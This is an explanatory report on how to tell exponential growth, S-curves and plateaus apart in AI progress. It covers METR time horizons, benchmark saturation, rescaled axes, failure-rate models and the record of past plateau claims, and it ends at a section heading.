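# Exponential Growth and Plateaus in AI Progress, and How to Tell Them Apart

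## Exponential growth, S-curves and plateaus

For several years, the most capable AI systems have improved at a pace that many researchers describe as exponential, meaning that they improve by roughly the same percentage in each period and the absolute gains keep growing. Others expect the curve to flatten soon or think it already has begun to. Both sides often use the same few data points, many of them from METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's figures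 for 15 leading models and found that the curve had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. METR argues in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an S-curve fits poorly because nobody has yet seen the growth slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up, or for confirmation of what they already believe.

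Ge and colleagues concede that continued exponential growth is plausible and that the data alone cannot rule out either reading. The mathematics of the curves explains why.

### The curves

A quantity y grows exponentially when its growth per unit of time is a fixed fraction of its current size. In symbols, dy/dt = r·y, and the solution is

y(t) = y₀·e^(rt)

where y₀ is the starting value and r the growth rate. To get the doubling time, set y equal to 2y₀. Then e^(rt) = 2, and t = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 divided by r. The size of y has dropped out, so the step from 1 to 2 takes exactly as long as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. A doubling time of seven months works out at a little more than a tripling every year. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line, and its steepness is r.

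Real processes run into limits, and the logistic curve is the simplest curve that includes one. Toby Ord derives it from the exponential in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) by subtracting a term for something like overcrowding, which is negligible at first and dominant later:

dy/dt = r·y − r·y²/K = r·y·(1 − y/K)

K is the ceiling. While y is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. Absolute growth is zero at y = 0 and y = K, and it peaks at y = K/2, the inflection point.

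The percentage growth rate, by contrast, equals r·(1 − y/K), so it falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point. Someone who watches absolute gains on a linear axis will therefore see them still growing when percentage growth has already slowed considerably. On a logarithmic axis, the logistic curve has no inflection point and flattens from the start, though imperceptibly at first.

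The following table compares an exponential curve with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 1,000. Both start at 1 and initially double once per period.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic as a share of exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 99% |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 94% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 49% |
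| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 20% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 6% |

After six periods both quantities have grown about sixtyfold, and they differ by 6%. After eight, two periods before the inflection point, they differ by a fifth. Measurements of AI are far too imprecise to detect a difference of that size. In January 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million would also barely change the first few rows. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve, because when the data cover only the left-hand side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

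Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Ord writes the general case as dy/dt = k·y^p. With p = 1 this is an ordinary exponential, with p = 0 it is a straight line, and with any p above 1 it is a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a definite date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a toy model of this kind in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the same chips that they are improving. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The model would stop applying before then, for example because building a chip takes some minimum time.

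Superexponential growth doesn't have to reach infinity at a fixed date. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is growing superexponentially, but if the pattern continues it still has a finite value at every future date. Ord's sketch of how AI might develop has four stages: exponential growth at the speed of human research, superexponential growth while AI takes over more of the work, faster exponential growth once AI does all of it, and finally the top of an S-curve. In this sketch, whether growth is exponential depends on the period being considered. The term "growth regime" also refers to a period, one in which the growth rate of a measure is stable or rising.

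### The bend in the hockey stick

Graphs of AI progress on an ordinary axis tend to look flat for years and then suddenly steep. If the growth is purely exponential, the percentage growth rate is the same before and after the bend.

The point where an exponential curve seems to bend upward depends on where the graph ends. Plotted up to period 8, the exponential column of the table reaches 256. At period 4 it is only at 16, about 6% of the graph's height, so the curve looks nearly flat until then and steep afterwards. Plotted up to period 14, the same column reaches 16,384 and passes 6% of the height at period 10. Everything on the earlier graph, including the apparent bend, now fits into the bottom 2%. If the bend is defined as the point where the curve passes 6% of the graph's height, it is always about four doublings before the right-hand edge, and extending the graph by a year moves it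 by a year.

Since e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs)·e^(rt), moving along an exponential by a time s has the same effect as stretching it vertically by a constant factor. Every part of the curve therefore has the same shape, and only the scale of the axis distinguishes one part from another. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the same property in terms of doublings, each of which adds as much as the entire history before it. The last doubling therefore always fills the upper half of the plot.

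A real trend break is a change of slope on a logarithmic axis. Switching from hours to minutes moves the whole line up without changing its slope, and a kink stays at the same date however the graph is drawn. In November 2026, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR reported what looks like such a kink. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the test scores of Anthropic's successive models began to climb about twice as steeply around October 2025. The scores are points on an index where steady gains already represent steady percentage growth, so a change of slope means the same thing as it would on a logarithmic axis. METR's best guess is that the company now improves its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The cause of the change is harder to check because Anthropic redacted much of METR's reasoning about it.

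One model above the trend line is not enough to show that progress has accelerated. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could handle 12-hour tasks, twice as long as those the leading model could handle two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. The same caution applies to a single model below the line, which people are quick to read as the start of a plateau.

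### What the vertical axis measures

Most measurements of AI start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are poor measures of long-run progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual cycle, in which models learn to ace a test almost as soon as it appears, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the new scores are not comparable with the old. A test is saturated once models have learned to ace it. Scores on a saturated test flatten at 100% because the models already answer every question correctly, so the flattening is not evidence that they have stopped improving.

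The time horizon is an attempt to get round this by using human working time as a common scale. METR's suite in 2026 contained 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The longest tasks are the weak spot: of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for five and estimated the rest. Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

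p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and METR estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 80% on the same curve. This length is h·4^(−1/β), so for a model with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

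This formula is itself a logistic curve, which can cause confusion. It describes one model at one moment across tasks of different lengths, and has no bearing on whether AI progress over time follows an S-curve. To track progress over time, METR plots each model's h against its release date, and this second plot is the one people argue about.

A horizon h of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average, and the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. All the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is untrue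 of most jobs, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work.

The measurements also become less reliable at long time horizons. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes how correcting one mistake in the fit lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A tenfold increase in human task time also isn't always the same increase in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

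The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into a single estimated score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This puts an old model tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one tested only on hard benchmarks on the same scale. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam repeats a rule of thumb that a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. He criticises both charts as guides to real work, but the rule explains why a straight line in ECI points and an exponential in hours can describe the same progress.

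This report also refers often to pretraining and reasoning models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. A reasoning model is trained further, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good results), to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in preview in September 2024. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 developers were training all major general-purpose models this way.

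### Four claims behind one word

When people say AI has plateaued, they may mean that one method now yields less for the same effort, that the best systems have stopped improving for now, that the technology is close to a ceiling, or that the present approach will never reach human-level intelligence, however well it does on tests. People regularly switch between these meanings, even though evidence for one often doesn't support another.

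Returns shrink when each gain in capability takes more input than the last. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) has to grow exponentially just to keep capabilities growing linearly. That would be a serious problem for whoever pays for the computers, but the systems would still improve every year. Progress can also continue because a second method takes over from the first. Ge and colleagues model AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They estimate that the base model's inflection point was in November 2024 and that reasoning's was in June 2026, with overall capability still climbing steeply in between.

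Bengio and colleagues likewise observed that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. The leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% within the year. They inferred that developers still had clever techniques to find and that continued improvement was likelier than a plateau. Ge and colleagues conclude more pessimistically from the same succession of methods that exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep coming. On either view, lower returns from pretraining are weak evidence about the overall progress of the best systems.

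A claim that there is a local plateau, or a pause in the progress of the best systems, describes results over a particular period and does not predict what comes next. It is the easiest of the four claims to check, given enough models and a test that they have not saturated. Ge and colleagues note that many researchers thought capabilities were levelling off before the reasoning models arrived, and that a second wave of improvement followed.

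Anyone who predicts a ceiling needs to say what the limit is. Ord lists quite different candidates: the limits of intelligence itself, the energy and matter available, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the information in the training data. A developer who runs out of useful training data may be nowhere near the limits of chips. Some of these ceilings could also be many orders of magnitude above present systems, in which case knowing that progress follows an S-curve would help a planner very little.

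The claim about human-level intelligence is the most compatible with unbroken exponential growth. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's suite. Such a system might still be unable to keep learning on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. He adds that much recent progress depends on training with answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on tasks without such answers.

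METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models lagged on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. People who expect exponential growth to continue and people who doubt the whole approach can both fairly cite that result. It would take a series of such tests over several generations of models to tell whether a skill is arriving late or is out of reach.

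Some of the claims imply others. If the technology has a ceiling below human level, the approach cannot reach human level, and if the best systems are close to any ceiling, their progress must soon slow. The reverse inferences do not hold. An approach can fall short of human intelligence in one respect while advancing rapidly in others, and a slowdown may have a temporary cause, such as a late delivery of chips. Diminishing returns in one method imply the other claims only if nothing replaces that method, and we cannot determine what people will invent next from a chart of past models.

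## How scales and graphs change the apparent shape of progress

A chart can also mislead readers about past progress, because the same models can seem to improve steadily, ever faster or hardly at all depending on the vertical axis.

### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model solves, and a percentage cannot grow exponentially for long. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes this point about four charts that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, published with exponential curves drawn through them. The curve for GDPval, a test of professional work, doubled every 237 days and reached 87% by 5 March 2026, so it would have passed 100% before the end of April. On the chart for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the eight newest models all lay below the curve. The article concludes that AI is improving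 along an S-curve and has begun to slow down.

Scores flatten near the top of a test no matter how fast the models are improving, so the article's conclusion about AI doesn't follow, although it is right about the curves.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, a result credited to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By February 2026 the best score was 84.6%. ARC Prize lists 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July, 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also gives the September figure. Scores rose by 82 percentage points in the first nine months and by 11 in the next nine.

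A common remedy is to convert the scores to log-odds. For a score p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the number of successes per failure. A model that scores 95% succeeds 19 times for every failure, and ln 19 is about 2.9. This scale has no upper limit, and it gives more weight to gains near the top. An increase from 50% to 90% is as large on this scale as an increase from 90% to 98.8%.

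| Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Log-odds | Log-odds if 4% of the tasks were unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.5 | −3.4 |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| November 2026 | 95.8% | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The log-odds also rose more slowly over time, by 5.2 in the first nine months and by 1.4 in the next nine. This slowdown is milder than the one in percentage points.

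The slowdown might be real, but log-odds would rise at the same rate as ability only if all the tasks were equally hard, and almost every model so far has failed the tasks that remain near the end. Faulty tasks would have an even stronger effect. The last column of the table shows the results if 4% of the tasks had no correct solution, an illustrative figure that would make 96% a perfect score. The gain is then 5.4 in the first nine months and 4.2 in the second, so most of the slowdown disappears. Whether the curve seems to bend can therefore depend on a small, unverified assumption about a few remaining tasks.

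*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the foundation tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that humans could solve every one, so the puzzles still unsolved are more likely to be very hard than broken. On the older ARC-AGI-1, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between June and November 2026 all stopped at exactly 98.5%. Their scores would vary if the models failed at random, so the same few puzzles probably stop all of them, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether those puzzles are hard or faulty.

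Some of the steep early rise, from 3% to 85%, may come from practice at this kind of puzzle. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used ARC's own code for matching numbers to colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation infers that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data. It believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on enough similar puzzles to make the test easier. Progress may have slowed later partly because more practice no longer helped.

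### A new test and a steep curve

While scores on ARC-AGI-2 were flattening, scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, rose sharply. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The best AI system scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

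These percentages are not shares of games won. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the scoring rule, which compares the number of actions a model takes on a level, a, with a typical human number, h:

level score = (h / a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Suppose every version of a model completes every level, the first version needs sixteen times as many actions as a person, and each new version needs half as many as the last. The scores are 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.3%, 25% and 100%. On a chart, this looks like years of failure followed by a sudden breakthrough, although each new version improved by the same factor.

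Astra's score rose mainly because it understood many more levels than earlier models did, so the squared penalty is probably not the main reason for the real jump. ARC Prize found that leading models mostly either fail to grasp a game or, once they grasp it, play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI models to solve games but waste many actions.

Test conditions matter more. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember between steps. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike and lets each model choose which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. It scored 96.7% with that harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".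 In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did so. The same mistake is easy to make from ARC Prize's results table, which lists both scores in one column without naming the harness. Plotting that column produces a nearly vertical line, but part of the rise comes from a change in test conditions.

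With the harness held fixed, the contrast remains. The Standard harness score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between GPT-5.6 Sol in July and Astra in September, while the same two models differ by only 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's own table also shows GPQA Diamond rising from 94.6% to 96.0%, while Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test of scientific computing tasks, rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. Progress appears to have almost stopped on the older tests and exploded on the newer ones, but neither group is a safe basis for judging progress overall. Companies choose which tests to publish, and benchmark designers aim for tasks that current models fail, so at any moment some test is likely to be in its steep middle stretch.

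### Straight lines in points, exponentials in hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by combining old and new tests. For each model it estimates a capability C, and for each benchmark a difficulty D, so that the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

where α determines how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. METR's formula for time horizons has the same form, with ln h in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D. In other words, METR's counterpart to an ECI score is the logarithm of the horizon, which is why a straight line in points can go with an exponential in hours.

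How many points make a doubling is an empirical matter. As an equation, the rule of thumb of about five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, which Naam applies in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to the models in METR's sample, is

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(points gained / 5)

The index rises by about 15 points a year, so the time horizon doubles about three times a year, or once every four months. A model line that starts with a one-hour horizon would reach 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. The index would gain the same 15 points each year, but the horizon would gain 7 hours in the first year and 448 in the third, or 64 times as many.

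The conversion becomes less reliable when people extend it. A noisy sample could hide the difference between five points per doubling and four or six, but four would imply about 2,400-fold growth over three years, and six about 180-fold. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applied the conversion to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR trusts its own measurements only up to 16 hours, so his estimate depends on the rule continuing to hold where nobody has tested it.

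### Whether any axis is the right one

The same models can trace a straight line or an exponential, and there is a good argument that neither shape is more correct than the other. Suppose we replace each capability score C that Epoch estimates with e^C. If we change the formula to match, the predicted benchmark scores stay exactly the same, so no benchmark result could support one version over the other. Yet if C rises in a straight line, e^C rises exponentially. We can learn from the data which model is better and how often each succeeds at which tasks, but not whether the gap between two weak models is as large as the gap between two strong ones.

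Seismologists have a similar choice of scales. Each step in earthquake magnitude means roughly 32 times as much energy, so they can describe the same earthquakes in modest steps or enormous ones. But they can measure energy independently of magnitude, and they know what each scale is useful for. Nobody has an independent measure of AI ability to check the points or the hours against.

However, changing the scale never changes the order of the models, and it can't create or remove a complete plateau. If this year's best model is exactly as good as last year's, the line is flat on every scale.

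A sudden change of pace survives too. Let y be the original measure and z = f(y) a smooth rescaling that keeps the order. By the chain rule,

dz/dt = f′(y)·dy/dt

Just before and just after the break, y has the same value, so f′(y) is also the same and cancels in the ratio of the two slopes. If progress abruptly doubles its pace in ECI points, it therefore does so in log-odds or hours too. A gradual acceleration or slowdown, however, can disappear or reverse on a different axis, because f′(y) changes along with y.

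A sharp break in a trend, such as the one METR reported at Anthropic around October 2025, is better evidence of a real change in progress than a gentle curve. But it can still mislead, because researchers estimate the slope on each side of the break from months of data, and over those months the scale can stretch or the mix of tests can change.

### The case for hours

People who prefer time horizons reasonably reply that an hour of human work has a meaning outside the graph. Employers pay for it, and a six-hour job takes twice as much labour as a three-hour one, whatever one's view of intelligence. A manager can use a three-hour horizon to decide which jobs are worth handing to an AI system, but an ECI score of 150 doesn't help with that decision unless someone first converts it into another measure.

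The reply works for the unit. It works less well for the claim that ability is growing exponentially.

Time horizons depend partly on whose hours are counted. METR times skilled professionals who are usually new to the task, and Naam says an expert in the exact field could be up to ten times faster. If experts were always ten times faster, every horizon would shrink tenfold. On a logarithmic axis, the line would drop by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every four months, but its slope would stay the same. If experts have a larger advantage on long tasks than on short ones, the slope would change too, so the measured growth rate would depend on whom METR hires.

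Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty either, as Fithian found for AI models. A problem slightly beyond what a person knows can also take them many times longer than one just within it. A pupil who knows the multiplication tables can answer in a second a question that another child needs a minute to work out, but few teachers would call the first pupil sixty times as good at mathematics.

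Taking hours as a measure of ability also leads to an odd conclusion. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about twice the best estimate of two months earlier. If ability is proportional to hours, those two months added about as much ability as the whole previous history of computing. Someone could accept that, but it is more natural to say that the models became somewhat better while the range of jobs they could do grew enormously, and that hours are a good measure of that range.

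The claim that the tasks AI can complete are getting exponentially longer is factual and has a meaningful unit, at least for the kinds of task that METR tests. Concluding that AI is getting exponentially smarter requires a further argument about how task length relates to ability. The most discussed proposal for that relation is a simple model of how agents fail.

### Failure minute by minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time that a task contains. The reason might be that long tasks consist of many steps, each of which can ruin the attempt. If the chance of failure per minute is q, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

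S(t) = (1 − q)^t

The 50% horizon is the t at which (1 − q)^t equals one half, which gives t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − q). The horizon is about 69 minutes with a failure chance of 1% per minute, and about 138 minutes with 0.5%. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may be unable to do two days' work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

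Now suppose that developers halve the failure rate at regular intervals. The table follows three measures of the same progress.

| Failure chance per minute | Success chance per minute | 50% horizon | Chance of completing an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 69 minutes | 1% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.3 hours | 9% |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 4.6 hours | 30% |
| 0.125% | 99.875% | 9.2 hours | 55% |
| 0.0625% | 99.9375% | 18 hours | 74% |
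| 0.03125% | 99.96875% | 37 hours | 86% |

The second column looks like a plateau because the agent started at 99% and has gained less than one percentage point. The third column is a perfect exponential, and the fourth is an S-curve that is already flattening. A critic with a benchmark of eight-hour tasks and an enthusiast with a horizon chart could agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether progress is slowing.

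On this model, agents need only make fewer mistakes to reach very long horizons, without any new kind of ability. That makes the exponential somewhat less impressive, but not trivial. Going from one mistake in 100 minutes to one in 3,200 would change what an agent is good for, and each halving of the mistake rate might be harder than the one before.

A real plateau could also arise in this model. Suppose training has no effect on the cause of some failures, and these failures occur at a rate of 0.1% per minute. Then the 50% horizon can never exceed about 11.5 hours. If the other failures start at 1% per minute and their rate halves repeatedly, the horizons are 63, 115, 198, 308 and 426 minutes. The first halving nearly doubles the horizon, while the last increases it by less than 40%. Looking for failures that persist from one AI model to the next could therefore give earlier warning of a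 ceiling than the horizon chart does.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found it to be between a sixth and a quarter, somewhat shorter than predicted. The two horizons did grow at nearly the same pace, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days, as the model predicts if the failure rate falls steadily.

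In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, recounts, a more flexible curve had changed his mind:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. A value between roughly 0.6 and 0.8 also reproduces the gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons. With k at 0.6, halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. Horizon growth would then exaggerate gains in reliability even more than under the original model.

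The new curve does not show whether the risk of failure falls as an agent works on a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths cannot show this. If half of all tasks carry a constant risk of 2% per minute and the other half 0.2%, the average risk across very short tasks is 1.1% per minute. By the hundredth minute, most attempts at the riskier tasks have failed, so the average risk among the surviving attempts is below 0.5% per minute. The risk appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

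Repeated attempts at the same task can avoid this problem. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at an equally difficult two-hour task. In METR's older data, five leading models succeeded twice at a task more often than they succeeded once at a task twice as long. Under Zhao's assumptions, this counts against a constant or falling failure rate. The newer data give mixed results that depend on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao suggests that agents may become more likely to fail as they get further into a task, or that human time may be a loose measure of difficulty, so that an agent can do some one-hour tasks almost always and others almost never.

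One assumption is that the attempts are independent. Attempts that METR ran together might share a technical fault, which would make their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task, so Zhao also compared attempts from different batches. The result for the five older models remained. But telling the two explanations apart requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

The second explanation fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always solved some tasks of about two hours and always failed at others. If this explanation is right, the horizon grows largely because whole kinds of task go from impossible to routine. Describing that growth as a steady fall in slips per minute would match the average but misrepresent how the improvement happens.

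### How people read the curves

Even with an agreed axis, people are bad at continuing an exponential curve by eye. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, showed participants a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extrapolate it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below 10% of the correct value. For a series that triples each year, such an answer is at least two years behind. The error was larger when growth was faster, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

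*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies of the same bias, conducted with Americans in late March 2020, as Covid-19 cases were multiplying. Participants tended to perceive the growth as linear. In the second and third studies, the researchers told some participants to avoid this mistake. Those participants gave higher estimates of the growth and, as a result, supported social distancing more. This is more encouraging than the result from 1975, though people who raise their estimates after a warning have not necessarily learned to extrapolate accurately.

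The straight line on a logarithmic axis is much easier to extend, but logarithmic graphs can be harder to understand. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the same Covid-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic graph and asked a basic question about it. About 84% of those with the linear graph answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also predicted the next stage of the pandemic less accurately, and the two groups differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred. METR's chart is available with either axis, and the general public may well draw different conclusions from the two versions.

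Experiments on exponential growth bias do not support expecting AI progress to continue, although some people cite the bias to argue that sceptics can't grasp an exponential. Wagenaar and Sagaria knew the correct continuation of their series because they had constructed it. With AI, people disagree about what the correct continuation is, and a sceptic who expects the curve to bend may understand exponentials perfectly well.

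The pandemic also shows the danger of the opposite mistake, assuming that exponential growth will continue. In late March 2020 the United States had about 100,000 confirmed cases, and the number was doubling roughly every three days. Extending that curve for five weeks would have given a forecast of more than 300 million cases, nearly the whole population. The actual count at the start of May was a little over one million.

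## The record of plateau claims and of overoptimistic forecasts

People who said in mid-April 2020 that US Covid-19 cases had stopped growing exponentially were right. People have made similar claims about AI repeatedly since 2022, often within days of a disappointing release, but the best systems have kept improving. Others have predicted large advances that did not arrive on time. Many claims of both kinds are now old enough to check, but the meaning of "plateau" often differs between a headline, the quotation under it and the evidence behind the quotation.

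### Marcus and the wall, March 2022

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the debate its most popular metaphor with the title of his 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In the text, he wrote more cautiously that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

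Marcus noted that DeepMind and others had built models larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 and found that the extra size helped little with toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. He also cited a Google paper which found that bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. Another of his examples was a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, in which a hand-written symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. Marcus also pointed out that the published scaling laws described how well models predict words, which isn't the same as comprehension, and that such regularities can stop, as Moore's law arguably had.

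The essay contains two of the four plateau claims. The first is that larger models were bringing diminishing returns. The second is that deep learning will never produce trustworthy, general intelligence without help from programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is the second of these claims.

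The first claim held up poorly against GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year and four days after the essay. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which DeepMind's Gopher had scored 60% in December 2021. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 95.3%, ten points more than GPT-3.5. Marcus had said that scaling was faltering in several areas, including reasoning and common sense.

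Marcus did better on truthfulness. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that after pretraining, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding common falsehoods, and that most of the improvement came from further training on human feedback. So size alone had not solved the problem, though the remedy wasn't the one he had recommended. NetHack also stayed hard, and the best language model tested in *BALROG* (Paglieri et al., 2024) scored about 1.5% on it.

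The second claim may be true, and no result from 2022 or 2023 could have refuted it, but it has become hard to say what evidence would count against it. Leading systems now write and run code, which is symbol manipulation of a kind, and in 2025 Marcus argued that this vindicated him. He also gave no date for the wall. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he had already written that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and added that he had anticipated as much in 2012.

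### Gates on GPT-5, October 2023

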